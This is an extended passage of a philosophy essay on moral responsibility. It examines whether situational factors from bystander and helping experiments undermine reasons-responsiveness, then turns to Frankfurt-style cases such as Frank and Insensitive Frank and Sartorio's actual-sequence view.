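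Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin (1969) had male students fill in questionnaires while a woman worked in the next room. The students then heard a recording of a loud crash and the woman crying that she couldn't move her foot. Some students were alone, and others were with a stranger who was working with the experimenters and ignored the cries.

Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) left dimes in the coin returns of public phones in shopping centres for some callers to find. As each caller walked away, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby, and the experimenters recorded whether the caller helped her pick them up.

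| Experiment | Favourable situation | Helped | Unfavourable situation | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darley and Batson | A few minutes to spare | 5 of 8 | Already late | 1 of 10 |
| Latané and Rodin | Alone | About 70% of 26 | With a stranger who ignored the cries | 1 of 14 |
| Isen and Levin | Found a dime | 14 of 16 | Found no dime | 1 of 25 |

The experimenters told 22 seminary students to go straight over, and 10 of them helped. Latané and Rodin also tested 20 pairs of strangers, neither of whom knew about the recording. If each person had been as likely to help as someone alone (70%), at least one of the two would have helped in 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% of the pairs. Somebody helped in only 40%.

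Warmke (2022), in *Responsibility and Situationism*, describes other experiments in which the feature that mattered seems even more trivial. When someone asked shoppers to change a dollar bill, 22% of men and 17% of women did so outside a clothing shop, but 45% of men and 61% of women did so outside shops that smelled of cinnamon rolls or cookies. In another experiment, a man with his arm in a cast dropped books while getting out of a car. 80% of passers-by helped him when there was only ordinary background noise, but only 16% did when a lawnmower was running.

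### How well the results have held up

The coin experiment has the worst replication record. Blevins and Murphy (1974) repeated it and found no effect. Levin and Isen (1975) reported that people who had found a dime were also more likely to post a letter left in the phone booth, but Weyant and Clark (1977) could not reproduce that result. A meta-analysis by Michael Carlson and colleagues (1988) did find that good moods tend to make people more helpful. So finding a coin may make some difference, but it is hard to believe that it raises the rate of helping from 4% to 88%.

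The groups in the seminary experiment were very small. Only one of the ten late students stopped, so one more would have doubled the rate. Anthony Greenwald (1975) also challenged Darley and Batson's conclusion that the topic of the talk made no difference. Of the students who were going to speak on the parable, 53% had helped, compared with 29% of those going to speak on jobs. This difference was not statistically significant, but Greenwald reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods and concluded that the data favoured an effect of the parable. The usual account of the experiment, that thinking about the Good Samaritan did not make students more likely to help, therefore goes beyond the evidence.

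Batson and several colleagues studied hurry again in 1978, varying how much the experimenter needed the participant to arrive on time. Hurry reduced helping mainly when participants thought that somebody was counting on them. This suggests that the seminary students who were running late were torn between two people who needed something from them, as Darley and Batson had suspected.

The effect of company is much better established. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that people are less likely to help when others are present, though the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. Yet when Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries, they saw at least one bystander step in during 91% of them. The two findings are compatible. If ten people are present and each has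 only a 20% chance of helping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 89%.

Hurry and the presence of other people also differ from a smell or a coin because they can bear on what a person ought to do. Being late is a reason to keep walking, but a talk on jobs for graduates is a poor reason to leave a sick man in a doorway. A stranger's calm is some evidence that nothing is wrong, but it is poor evidence when a woman is crying out that she can't move her foot. People in these situations may still be responding to reasons, but giving too much weight to the less important ones.

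### What the situation might prevent

Warmke quotes Dana Nelkin's description of the participants as apparently "stuck" acting for bad reasons, or at least not acting for good ones. He argues that this worry differs from the worry about determinism, because a smell could make people more likely to help without determining that they do. It is also more than a worry about luck, because the situations a person meets are always partly a matter of luck, even when he plainly acts freely in them.

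A feature of the situation could keep a seminary student from noticing that the man needs help, from seeing this as a reason to stop, or from acting on that reason once he sees it. Warmke thinks only the last two would threaten the student's reasons-responsiveness. He compares the student who doesn't notice to someone whose view of the man is blocked by a metal shield. That person has an excuse, but only because he didn't know about the man, and his capacity to respond to reasons is intact.

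The comparison isn't quite fair, because a metal shield would block anybody's view, while hurry affects the student's own attention. If he had cared more about strangers, he might have noticed the man despite being late. Warmke accepts that the answer depends on whether the capacity to respond to reasons includes some capacity to perceive one's surroundings. When Darley and Batson interviewed the students afterwards, most remembered the man and mentioned that he might have needed help. Some seemed to have realised this only after passing him. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had understood and walked on anyway. The late students therefore probably failed in different ways.

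They probably also differed in what they would have done in other circumstances. If we assume for simplicity that the small groups were representative, about 63% of such students would stop with time to spare and 10% would stop when late. Between 53% and 63% would therefore stop with time to spare but not when late. Roughly a third would walk past either way, and hurry is a poor excuse for them. Nobody watching the students walk past could have told these two kinds apart.

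### Would they have stopped for a man on fire?

The most common defence of ordinary people's responsibility appeals to what they would do in other scenarios. Warmke calls this the modal strategy, and lists Brink, Marcela Herdova and Stephen Kearns, and McKenna and himself among those who have used it. He asks whether the seminary students would have stopped for a man who was on fire or had an axe in his skull. They surely would have, so being late didn't remove their capacity to respond to people in need, even if it affected how they used it. Brink argues that responsibility depends on having the capacity and not on using it, since we don't excuse weak-willed people for failing to use theirs.

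Herdova and Kearns concede more to the situationists. They think that situational factors do impair people's responsiveness to reasons and probably make them less responsible, but that people usually remain responsive enough to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. Warmke's own conclusion, which he calls pessimistic realism, allows that the situation may interfere with how people use their capacities or slightly reduce the range of reasons they can respond to. He does not think people generally stop being responsible in either case, but he suggests that we should often blame them less and forgive them more readily.

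The example of the man on fire plays the same role in this argument as the fire in Fred's house, and it raises the same doubt about whether a late student could have responded to a man who was only coughing and groaning.

The experiment itself offers better evidence. Five of the eight students with time to spare stopped for the same man, who behaved in the same way. The experimenters assigned the conditions, so we have no special reason to think the late students cared less about strangers. Many of them would probably have stopped too if they had not been late, even without an axe or a fire. But the students we want to assess were late, and it isn't clear that what they would have done with time to spare bears on their responsibility.

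### Which situations count

In *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, Sartorio (2018) turns this doubt into a general objection. To find out whether a late student is responsive to reasons, we have to hold some features of his situation fixed and vary others. If we vary how late he is, we learn how a student with time to spare would respond. If we hold everything fixed, he does what he did, and we learn nothing about his other responses. Sartorio calls this the demarcation problem and, in a passage that Warmke quotes, asks for "some principled criterion" for deciding what to hold fixed in each case.

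Theo, an invented student, was late and walked past the man. The table shows what he would do as we hold more of his situation fixed.

| What stays the same | What varies | What Theo does |
|---|---|---|
| His ordinary deliberation | How late he is, where he is and who needs help | Stops in most scenarios |
| His deliberation and his lateness | Where he is and who needs help | Stops for a lost child or a lot of blood, but rarely for a groan |
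| His deliberation, his lateness, the doorway and the groaning man | Details such as the weather | Never stops |

Theo looks responsive in the top row and unresponsive in the bottom row, although nothing about him has changed. Fischer and Ravizza tell us to hold the mechanism fixed, but we can't use that to choose between the rows unless we already know whether being in a hurry is part of the mechanism. The same question came up about the concertgoer who deliberates well at home but not at the box office.

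One answer, from Manuel Vargas, is that responsiveness is relative to circumstances. To judge a hurried person, we should look at other situations in which he is hurried. This points us to the middle row, which does seem the most relevant of the three. Herdova and Kearns argue that the experiments don't justify departing from Fischer and Ravizza in this way, and point out that on Vargas's view, situations will undermine responsibility more often. That consequence may be correct, so it isn't much of an objection. A greater difficulty is that "hurried" is only one description of Theo's circumstances. He was also ten minutes late for a talk, on a cold day, with somebody waiting for him. Each description picks out a different set of scenarios, and Vargas needs a reason to prefer one of them. Heering raised a similar difficulty about Razvan, whose jealousy depended on the tilt of his wife's head.

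Warmke considers a procedure that might avoid the problem. We first ask whether the situation has damaged one of the agent's relevant capacities. If it has, we hold the damaged capacity fixed and see whether the agent would still respond to a sensible range of reasons. If it hasn't, the agent failed to use an intact capacity. Brink calls the first kind of failure a competence error and the second a performance error.

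But the procedure can't start until we know which kind of error we are dealing with, and Warmke admits that this may just move the problem somewhere else. He imagines that somebody secretly gives him a drug that makes him much less attentive to other people for half an hour, though not completely inattentive. He keeps his usual capacities in an ordinary sense, but the drug still seems to excuse him. If hurry makes Theo equally inattentive, it is hard to see why hurry shouldn't excuse him too. Theo knew he was in a hurry and could have allowed for it, whereas the victim of the drug had no warning, but that is a difference in what they knew, not in their capacities.

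Sartorio's own solution is to look for the agent's sensitivity to reasons in the actual causes of the action. In *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Demarcation Problem* (2024), Taylor Cyr and Andrew Law reply that her account has a serious demarcation problem too. They agree with her that the problem is serious for theories that rely on other scenarios, and they sketch an account inspired by hers that they hope will avoid it. The problem could return even for a theory about actual causes. No agent is sensitive to every possible reason, so such a theory still has to say which reasons an agent must be sensitive to, and Theo is sensitive to some and not to others.

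### Behaviour over time

Another way to avoid choosing among possible scenarios is to ask how the mechanism behind a person's actions behaves in the actual world over time, as Vincent (2013) proposes in *Blame, desert and compatibilist capacity*. On her reading, Fischer and Ravizza ask how the mechanism would behave at one moment in a range of possible worlds. She thinks this test can't justify blame or retributive punishment.

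Suppose Theo walks past the man in March, feels ashamed when he hears that the man was ill, and in April stops for a woman in the street although he is late again. We seem to learn more about Theo from this than from his imagined reaction to an axe. In ordinary life, too, we treat somebody who neglects us once and then takes more care quite differently from somebody who keeps neglecting us despite repeated complaints.

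The proposal still needs a rule for which of Theo's later actions count. If he is never late again, we learn nothing about how he behaves when he is late, and if he is late only for trains, we have to decide whether that is similar enough to being late for a talk. A person's actual life also contains far fewer situations than the possible scenarios it would replace. If Theo dies the day after he walks past the man, there are no later actions to examine, and it would be strange if his responsibility on the day depended on how long he lived afterwards. His later conduct may be better understood as evidence of a capacity he already had when he walked past, but then we still have to explain what having that capacity consists in.

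### Capable people who fail anyway

In *The Hard Problem of Responsibility*, McGeer and Pettit (2015) distinguish between generic and specific capacities. They think that responsibility for a choice requires the specific capacity to respond to reasons in making that choice. To have this capacity, the agent would have to respond to the reasons in most situations similar to the actual one.

This is much more demanding than clause 4. Theo rarely stops for a groaning man when he is late, so he would fail it if the similar situations are those in which he is late. Ruth, another invented student, was late and walked past the man, but she would have stopped in nine out of ten similar situations. She had the specific capacity, so she meets the standard for responsibility.

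But it is now harder to see why anyone should *blame* Ruth. She is nearly always sensitive to reasons of this kind, so something unusual must have gone wrong this time, perhaps just a random lapse in her brain. When a good golfer misses an easy putt, her friends console her. If Ruth's failure was a similar glitch, it seems we should console her too. McGeer and Pettit call this the hard problem. Theo avoids blame because he fails so often that he seems to lack the capacity, but Ruth fails so rarely that she seems to avoid blame as well.

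One could object that most failures of this kind aren't glitches. Ruth may have seen that the man was ill and decided that her talk mattered more. Unlike a missed putt, her decision would then have an explanation that we can hold against her. I think this objection is right but incomplete.

But Ruth would have given more weight to the man in nine out of ten similar situations, so something must also explain why she gave him less weight this time. If that was chance, there is still a glitch, but it is in her decision instead of her action.

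McGeer and Pettit answer that people develop and maintain the capacity to respond to reasons partly because others hold them to account, so it is unlike a fixed property such as the solubility of salt. Telling Ruth that she could have stopped reports a fact about her, but it also treats her as someone who can do better and urges her to do so. Expecting others to respond in this way helps people stay alert to reasons. Blame therefore has a purpose that consolation lacks, because it helps to build the capacity it presupposes.

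Some evidence suggests that people can become better at helping. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1978) tested students two weeks after a lecture and found that 43% of those who had heard about the bystander effect helped somebody in apparent need, compared with 25% of other students. But the lecture informed the students who heard it without blaming them. If teaching or sympathetic advice can build the capacity just as well, McGeer and Pettit have not yet explained why we should blame Ruth.

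Their answer also seems to justify blame by its effects, while the original question was whether Ruth deserves it. If only effects mattered, it could be right to blame someone for a failure that wasn't hers, if that would improve her. McGeer and Pettit can reply that they are explaining the point of a whole practice, which works only if people blame those who had the capacity and failed to use it. This explains why it would be wrong to blame the innocent person, but it doesn't show that Ruth deserves blame, unless deserving blame just means meeting the standards of a practice worth having.

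### A reliable performer who makes a rare error

In *The Fallibility Paradox*, Chandra Sripada (2019) describes an agent even more reliable than Ruth. She performs a fairly demanding psychological task over a long series of trials and is deeply committed to doing her best. Her mental processes are so reliable that she counts as reasons-responsive on every trial. But she is human, so she will inevitably make a few errors. Sripada argues that reasons-responsiveness theories imply that she is morally responsible for these errors, although she is powerless to prevent them.

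To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she has a 0.5% chance of making an error on each trial, independently of the others. She is almost certain to succeed on any one trial, but over 1,000 trials she should expect about five errors, and her chance of making none is less than 0.7% (0.995^1000).

A defender of the theory could say that Sripada's performer was able to avoid each error, even though she couldn't avoid them all. Somebody with enough money for any one of ten coats can't buy all ten, but he can still choose which one to buy. But the performer, unlike the buyer, doesn't choose which trials to get wrong. She is already trying as hard as she can when an error occurs, and she couldn't have decided to do anything more on that trial.

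Fischer and Ravizza could also say that she is responsible but not blameworthy, as they say of Fred. This reply works better here because her errors express no disregard for anyone. But then she escapes blame because of her commitment. Someone equally reliable who made the same error because he had stopped caring would not escape blame this way, so reliability can't determine which of them to blame.

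People seem to hold each other responsible for some lapses that nobody chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses a case that Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas devised. Randy promises Al that he will buy bourbon on his way to the office. Before he reaches the shop, he starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and he remembers the bourbon only when he arrives at work. He never decided to break his promise, but it seems appropriate for him to apologise.

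The encyclopedia entry connects the case to a model from cognitive science in which the mind assigns a value to each thing a person could attend to, and the person attends to whatever has the highest value. As Randy neared the shop, the value of thinking about bourbon should have risen, but it didn't rise enough to displace thoughts of his paper. The process that assigns these values normally adjusts to a person's goals and surroundings. Murray and Vargas therefore think Randy had the kind of control that responsibility requires, even though he forgot.

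By the same reasoning, Sripada's performer has this kind of control too, so such control can't explain why only Randy seems to owe an apology. Perhaps the difference is that Randy could have done more. He could have written himself a note, or put off thinking about his paper until he had passed the shop, and he might have done so if the errand had mattered more to him. The performer has no such precautions left to take. McGeer and Pettit's answer also fits Randy better, because a complaint from Al may well make Randy more careful next time, while blame can't make the performer try any harder.

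Ruth could be like either of them. She might have been doing all that anyone could to stay alert to other people, or she might have let herself think only about the talk because a stranger in a doorway didn't matter much to her. Her stopping nine times out of ten is consistent with both.

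## Two killers with the same motives and different counterfactual profiles

Ruth's counterfactual profile fits more than one explanation of her failure to stop. Conversely, Sartorio has described two killers whose actions appear to have the same causes but whose profiles differ.

Frank shoots a man called Furt out of revenge. He would have held back if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him to survive. Insensitive Frank shoots an enemy of his own for similar reasons, but he would have fired even if he had known that his victim had five such children. In fact, neither victim has any children, and neither killer thinks about whether his victim does.

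Hu (2022), in *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance*, expects a reasons-responsiveness theorist to conclude that Frank is responsible and Insensitive Frank is not. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, indifference to children is not enough to support that conclusion. A killer who would ignore the children but put his gun away if he saw a police car still reacts to one sufficient reason, so he satisfies clause 4. We therefore have to treat the children as standing for sufficient reasons in general, and suppose that no such reason would have stopped Insensitive Frank.

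### Why the pair is a problem

The trouble comes from combining this verdict with the actual-sequence view:

1. Frank has the control that responsibility requires and Insensitive Frank does not, because only Frank was responsive to reasons.
2. Whether someone has this control depends only on the actual causes of the action.
3. So two people can differ in control only if the actual causes of their actions differ in some relevant way.
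4. The two shootings have the same relevant causes, such as a desire for revenge and a belief that the victim should die.
5. So the two men do not differ in control, which contradicts premise 1.

Many philosophers draw premise 2 from Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black. For premise 3, Hu quotes Sartorio's slogan, "no difference in freedom without a difference in the causal sequence". Fischer and Ravizza accept both ideas that lead to the contradiction. If only actual causes matter, it is hard to see how it could matter what a killer would have done about children who never existed. Hu calls this the challenge of irrelevance.

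Hu thinks that arguments about what belongs to the "actual sequence" can easily become disputes about words, and restates the problem in terms of explanation. According to a principle David Palmer formulated, a fact that is irrelevant to the causal explanation of an action is also irrelevant to the agent's responsibility for it. Frank's responsiveness seems irrelevant to the explanation of his action because he never used it. Similarly, if a fragile glass falls and doesn't break, its fragility doesn't seem to explain why it stayed whole. Hu adds that philosophers who are unmoved by Frankfurt's story also face the problem if Gunnar Björnsson and Karl Persson are right that holding someone responsible involves judging that his motives do a lot to explain what he did.

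Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt. If the two men were exactly alike in mind, body and surroundings, and nothing happened by chance, they would have reacted the same way to news of five children. So there must be some actual difference between them. The dispute is whether that difference helped to produce the shootings or was merely present when they happened.

### Absent reasons as causes

Sartorio rejects premise 4. She thinks that when people act freely, the causes of their actions include both reasons to act and the absence of sufficient reasons not to. Whittle (2018), in *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom*, quotes her definition, which requires the agent to act on the basis of such absences "for an appropriately wide range of such reasons". On this account, one cause of Frank's shot is that Furt didn't have five children to support. The other victim's childlessness did not help cause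 Insensitive Frank's shot, because he would have fired however many children the victim had. The two shootings therefore have different causal histories.

Causes of this kind are more familiar than they sound. In *Replies to Critics* (2018), Sartorio describes a prudent driver, Ann, who keeps going partly because no ambulance is approaching with its siren on. Ann may not be thinking about ambulances, but Sartorio argues that she is responding to their absence in the actual world, not just that she would act differently if one appeared. In *An Actual Sequence View of Freedom*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Sartorio compares someone who freely eats an apple with someone who has an irresistible compulsion to eat one every hour. The free eater eats it partly because he doesn't believe that it will give him a stomach ache or that he is depriving anyone else. The compulsive eater would eat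 it regardless, so the explanation of his action is much simpler.

The account also gives a plausible result for Fred, who would leave his house only for something like a fire. The absence of a fire helps explain why he stayed in, but the absence of a funeral or a farewell party doesn't, and one absence is not a wide range. Sartorio can therefore excuse him without deciding whether someone who can react to one reason can react to any. But she has to say how wide the range must be, much as McKenna has to say how many reactions to require.

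Hu objects that if absences can be causes, too many of them will be. If someone stays home for the weekend because no interesting films are on, the absence of brutal intruders would also be a cause of his staying in. Following Helen Beebee, Hu sees no tenable way to separate the relevant absences from the irrelevant ones. Randolph Clarke also mentions a space alien who might have stood ready to destroy Frank.

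Sartorio can answer much of this objection because her account uses only absences of *reasons*. An alien who destroyed Frank without warning would stop him without giving him a reason to stop, so the alien's absence has no bearing on his sensitivity to reasons. The absence of intruders isn't a problem for her account either, since a person who would leave home to escape them is sensitive to that reason. To accommodate philosophers who deny that absences can cause anything, Sartorio accepts Pereboom's suggestion that absences could help *explain* an action without causing it, as a gardener's failure to water some orchids explains why they died.

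Whittle has a different worry, which is that nothing in Frank's mind corresponds to the absence of five children. The only ground for calling that absence a cause is that Frank would not have shot Furt if he had thought there were five children, and Fischer and Ravizza rely on the same sort of fact. Sartorio replies that such facts matter on her view only if they help determine what actually caused or explained the action, whereas Fischer and Ravizza count them even if they don't. The two views do differ in principle, but it is hard to find a case where the difference affects the verdict. Fischer and Ravizza hold the actual mechanism fixed, and if news of the children would have stopped that mechanism, it is natural to say that the mechanism ran to completion partly because no such news arrived.

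Clarke doubts that causes can capture everything that matters about sensitivity to reasons. A negligent person may miss a reason that is right in front of her, and she might have missed many others, even though she was able to notice them all. That ability seems important to her freedom, but neither those reasons nor their absence caused what she did. Sartorio answers with the example of someone who steps on your foot without seeing it. If he would still have done so with you yelling and a flashing sign pointing at your foot, he was not able to respond to reasons of that kind. If he was able to respond, then the absence of yelling and signs was part of what he was responding to.

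This answer shows that a person can respond to some reasons while overlooking others, but it doesn't show that he could have responded to the one he overlooked. Frank's case has the same gap. He already had a sufficient reason not to shoot, since Furt would die, and he didn't act on it. The example of the five children shows only that a *further* reason would have moved him, much as the fire would have moved Fred.

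Clarke also points out that someone who is completely out of touch with reality could be sensitive to her own insane beliefs and desires. Sartorio accepts this and adds that the reasons and absences among the causes must form understandable patterns. Her account therefore includes clause 2 of Fischer and Ravizza's standard and has the same difficulties with Tony, whose pattern has a single gap.

### The neuroscientist and the telephone

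Frank can also be put in Jones's position, with a neuroscientist's device in place of Black. The device will make him choose to shoot Furt if he is about to choose otherwise, but it stays off. Sartorio holds that Frank acts freely. But if he had learned of five children, the device would have switched on and he would have shot Furt anyway. The shot no longer depends on the absence of children, so it is less clear that their absence helped cause it.

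Sartorio relies here on a difference-making principle, on which something causes an effect only if its absence would not also have caused that effect. The effect could still have occurred without the cause. News of the children would have triggered the device, which would have caused the shot, but Sartorio denies that the news would have caused the shot. The absence of such news therefore meets this condition.

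This reasoning works only if causation isn't transitive, so that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. For example, if a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life, it would be strange to say that the boulder caused her to survive. The boulder threatened her survival, and she escaped it. In the same way, news of the children would have threatened to prevent the shooting, and the device would have removed the threat. But Clarke notes that Sartorio's principle states only a necessary condition for being a cause. The absence of children may satisfy it without being a cause of Frank's shot.

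Whittle also questions Sartorio's principle itself. Suppose Frank is so weak-willed that he might lose his nerve even after deciding to kill Furt. If he decides to do it, the device shuts down, but if he doesn't, the device guarantees that he kills Furt anyway. Frank decides to kill Furt and goes through with it, so his decision seems to be a cause of the death. But not deciding would have made the death more likely, so it arguably would have caused the death too. The principle does not allow a decision to cause a death that its absence would also have caused.

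In another of Whittle's cases, Frank knows about the device and wants to use it as an excuse. He distracts himself with a gripping film so that he won't make the decision, and waits for the device to take over. Whittle thinks he is responsible for Furt's death whether or not he decides on it, which would be another counterexample. Sartorio compares him to an assassin who notices a second assassin and, to avoid blame, lets the second do the shooting. She thinks the first assassin does avoid blame for the death, though not for his murderous intent. This seems right, since he couldn't have prevented the death and he left somebody else to bring it about. But it doesn't remove the difficulty about the weak-willed Frank.

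Sartorio's cases Phones and No Phones create the opposite difficulty. A witness sees a man being robbed and beaten, and decides out of fear and laziness not to call the police. In Phones, he could easily have called them, but in No Phones the lines are down, though he doesn't know it. He seems responsible for failing to call only in Phones, even though his motives and decision are the same in both cases. This looks like a counterexample to premise 3.

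Sartorio replies that whether one thing causes another can depend on facts outside the process that connects them. In Phones, the witness's fear and laziness cause his failure to call the police. In No Phones, the lines are down, so his fear and laziness cause only his failure to try.

But Whittle uses another of Sartorio's examples to ask why the neuroscientist's device doesn't cut the causal connection between a person's motives and the result, if a broken telephone line can. In the example, a man on a runaway horse steers it down a road to Rome because he wants it to hurt Romans, not knowing that all the roads lead there. According to Sartorio, his steering doesn't cause their injuries, because the horse would have hurt Romans whichever road he chose. But Frank would also have killed Furt whichever way his deliberation went.

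Part of Sartorio's answer is that actions and omissions have different causal structures. Peter Graham suggested to her a version of the telephone case in which Pete decides by himself not to call the police, but a neuroscientist would have forced him to if necessary. Sartorio distinguishes Pete's decision *not* to pick up the phone, which is a mental act, from his failure to decide to pick it up, which is an omission. She thinks he fails to call the police because of the omission. Since the neuroscientist would not have let him decide to call, Sartorio concludes that he is not responsible for the omission or its results.

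| Case | Obstacle to doing otherwise | What the agent is responsible for, according to Sartorio |
|---|---|---|
| Frank with the device | The device would have forced him to choose to shoot | Shooting Furt |
| Phones | None | Failing to call the police |
| No Phones | The lines are down | Deciding not to call, but not failing to call |
| Pete with a neuroscientist | The neuroscientist would have forced him to decide not to call | Deciding not to call, but not failing to call |

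These verdicts are consistent, but the difference between Frank and Pete is hard to accept. Each makes a bad decision for his own reasons while a neuroscientist stands by, and nothing interferes with what follows. Sartorio holds Frank responsible for the result and Pete only for the decision, only because Frank's decision results in an action and Pete's in an omission.

Clarke finds a further tension in this treatment of omissions. If a large reward would have been a reason for Frank to hold back, then the absence of that reason is somebody's failure to offer the reward, which is an omission. If an omission can't cause something that would have happened anyway, then the missing offer can't have caused Frank's shot, because the device would have made him shoot even if someone had offered the reward.

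Sartorio suggests that choices may differ from events outside the agent in this respect. A driver who moves off at a green light is responding to the lack of sirens, even if a neuroscientist would otherwise have forced him to move off. Suppose he later misses his usual turning and arrives late at work. If roadworks had closed that street anyway, missing the turning doesn't seem to have made him late. Sartorio thinks the difference may arise because people have dispositions to respond to reasons, which can operate even when the choice was bound to happen. She agrees that this needs more explanation.

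The suggestion is good, but it brings Sartorio closer to Fischer and Ravizza. Whittle asks us to imagine that the device is part of Frank, like a tumour. Frank as a whole would then be unresponsive to reasons, like Jones. Only his process of deliberation would respond to them, and that process is a mechanism of the kind Sartorio wanted to avoid.

Her 2016 book, *Causation and Free Will*, claims that causation isn't transitive, that it depends partly on outside facts, that causes make a difference, and that absences can be causes. Anić and Pećnjak (2020), in *Free will, causation, and Sartorio's Causation and Free Will*, argue that these features don't fit together. Sartorio says her main thesis doesn't need all of them. The thesis is only that freedom depends on the actual causes and on whatever makes them the causes. This makes it easier to defend but less distinctive, because someone who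 bases responsibility on abilities can accept it too if, as Whittle thinks, an agent's abilities determine what caused the action.

### Dispositions and explanation

Fischer doesn't need absences to reject premise 4. In *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence* (2012), he allows the actual sequence to include dispositions, even though we need other possible worlds to analyse them. Frank's shot came from a mechanism that was disposed to respond to reasons, and Insensitive Frank's did not, so the two actual sequences differ.

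In her interview with Marshall, Sartorio objects that properties of this kind do not explain the behaviour. The objection has some force against Fischer, because he accepts a version of Palmer's principle. On his version, a fact that doesn't help to explain why an agent acted as he did is irrelevant to whether the agent is responsible "at all", meaning to at least some degree for at least something. This qualification doesn't help Fischer here, because Insensitive Frank is meant to lack the control that any responsibility for the shooting requires. Fischer therefore has to show that responsiveness helped to explain Frank's shot. Showing that Frank was responsive when he fired isn't enough, because he also had properties at that moment, such as his shoe size, that don't help to explain the shot.

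Hu tries to fill this gap with David Lewis's theory of explanation, on which explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. That information need not identify a cause. We can explain why a glass broke by saying that it was fragile, even if the cause was its molecular structure rather than its fragility, because we learn from this that the glass had some suitable structure.

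Hu rejects the suggestion that Frank's responsiveness matters because it gives us information about nearby scenarios in which he holds back. Black's presence also gives us information about nearby scenarios, and Frankfurt's argument requires Black to be irrelevant. We must instead learn something from Frank's responsiveness about what actually led to the shot.

Hu thinks we can learn about Frank's beliefs and desires from his responsiveness to reasons. Frank believes that Furt should die, but if he had heard about the children, he would have hesitated, reconsidered and given up the belief. Insensitive Frank has a belief with similar content that no evidence would dislodge. (His problem might instead be an irresistible desire.) On a functionalist account, a mental state is the belief it is because of what it tends to cause and what tends to change it. The two beliefs are therefore different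 kinds of state despite their similar content, and each helped to cause a shooting. So if we know that Frank was responsive, we know that normal mental states produced his action, whereas knowing that Black was waiting nearby doesn't tell us what kind of mental states produced Jones's.

This is the most promising defence of the possible-scenario account, because it identifies an actual difference between the two men and places it among the causes. But Lewis's theory is very permissive. If a red brick breaks a window, "a red brick hit it" gives us information about the causal history, though the colour made no difference. Hu needs to show that a belief's openness to evidence is more relevant to the shooting than the brick's colour to the broken window. Hu answers that closed beliefs are abnormal, like the delusion of a patient who can't stop believing that an impostor has replaced his friend,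 and that abnormal states typically undermine responsibility. This is plausible for the delusion, but less so for a man who has hated somebody for so long that he no longer listens to anything in that person's favour. His belief may be just as fixed, but most people wouldn't excuse him for acting on it.

Heering would drop the other scenarios, as he does in the case of the jealous husband Razvan. He holds that for an action to be a *response* to a reason, the two must fit together non-accidentally. If you run downstairs for no particular reason and the hotel turns out to be on fire, you did what you had reason to do, but only by luck.

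A causal connection between a reason and an action isn't enough to rule out luck. In one of Heering's examples, Miriam realises that her climbing partner is about to drop her into a crevasse, which gives her a reason to drop him first. The realisation makes her so nervous that she drops him by accident. Her reason caused what she did, but she wasn't responding to it. Heering points out that Sartorio also faces this problem. Sartorio has to say that reasons and their absences must cause the action in the right way, and she has to explain what that way is.

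Most philosophers try to explain the non-accidental connection between a reason and an action by looking at whether the action would have followed the reason in enough other scenarios. Heering calls this modalism. He objects that a demon who would have interfered in nearby scenarios can spoil the pattern without affecting the actual response, and that an accidental connection can happen to hold across many scenarios. He proposes instead that two facts fit together non-accidentally if they have a unified explanation, one that we can't divide into independent explanations of each. If you run downstairs for no reason during a fire, the fire and your running have separate explanations, but if you run because you have noticed the fire, the explanation of your running has to include the fire.

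If Heering is right, the fact that the two killers would have acted differently about the children doesn't by itself mean that they differ in control. We have to ask whether each man exercised a capacity to respond to reasons when he fired. Heering allows that people can exercise a capacity badly, so Frank may have exercised his when he let revenge outweigh a man's life. The same could be true of Insensitive Frank, unless he had no such capacity or something else produced his action. This avoids the contradiction by giving up the explanation in premise 1. But it also makes it more important to know how exercising a capacity badly differs from not exercising it, and the obvious way to find out is to ask what else the person would have responded to.

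### Which Frank fired?

It would be odd to blame Insensitive Frank more for this shooting because he would also have committed a worse one. He may well seem worse to someone with no theory in mind, since he would have taken a father away from five children, but neither man did that. His readiness to kill the father is part of his character, and it affects how much he is to blame for the actual shooting only if it shows in how little he cared about the man he shot.

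Hu thinks we would probably absolve Insensitive Frank, because his unresponsiveness points to something pathological. That seems right if his belief was like a delusion and nothing anyone said could have changed it. But the description of the case also fits a man who would have thought about the children, recognised that they were a strong reason not to shoot, and decided that revenge mattered more. Such a man can understand reasons and act on them, and would probably have put the gun away if a police car had come round the corner. He is no less responsible than Frank. To decide whether to excuse Insensitive Frank, we therefore need to know why five children would not have stopped him.

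An observer would find it hard to tell which man had fired, because the bullet, the motive and the confession could all be the same. We could ask each man whether he would have shot a father of five, but either might lie, and Insensitive Frank might sincerely believe that he would have held back. We could also falsely tell both men afterwards that the victim had five children, and see who was horrified. But horror would not show that a man would have held back, because someone who has taken revenge may regret things that would not have stopped him beforehand.

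The weeks before the shooting might offer better evidence. Suppose the killer first suspected somebody else of wronging him, then checked the facts and dropped the suspicion. At that time, his belief about who deserved to die was open to evidence, and Hu thinks this openness separates the two men. It would be even stronger evidence if he had once given up an attempt because the victim had a child with him. If he had only changed the time and place to avoid getting caught, this would show that he could respond to reasons about how to kill his enemy, but not to reasons against killing him.

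Even rerunning the day might not settle the matter. If the neuroscientist had fitted both men with devices, and each had learned that his enemy had five children, both would still have fired, but Frank's device would have switched on.

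## A principled captain and a compulsive rescuer

Frank and Insensitive Frank fired for much the same reasons but would have acted differently from each other in other scenarios. In a 2019 review of Sartorio's book, Alex Kaiserman and Daniel Kodsi describe the opposite kind of pair, two people who would act alike in many other scenarios, though only one of them seems responsible.

An army captain abandons her mission to try to rescue a stranded member of her regiment. She is so committed to leaving no one behind that she would have gone even if it had been wrong, for instance because the risk was too great or the mission too important. If she fails, she will have to answer for her decision. Kaiserman and Kodsi compare her to someone with a compulsion to respond to distress signals. He might act just as she does in various scenarios, but they don't think he would be acting freely.

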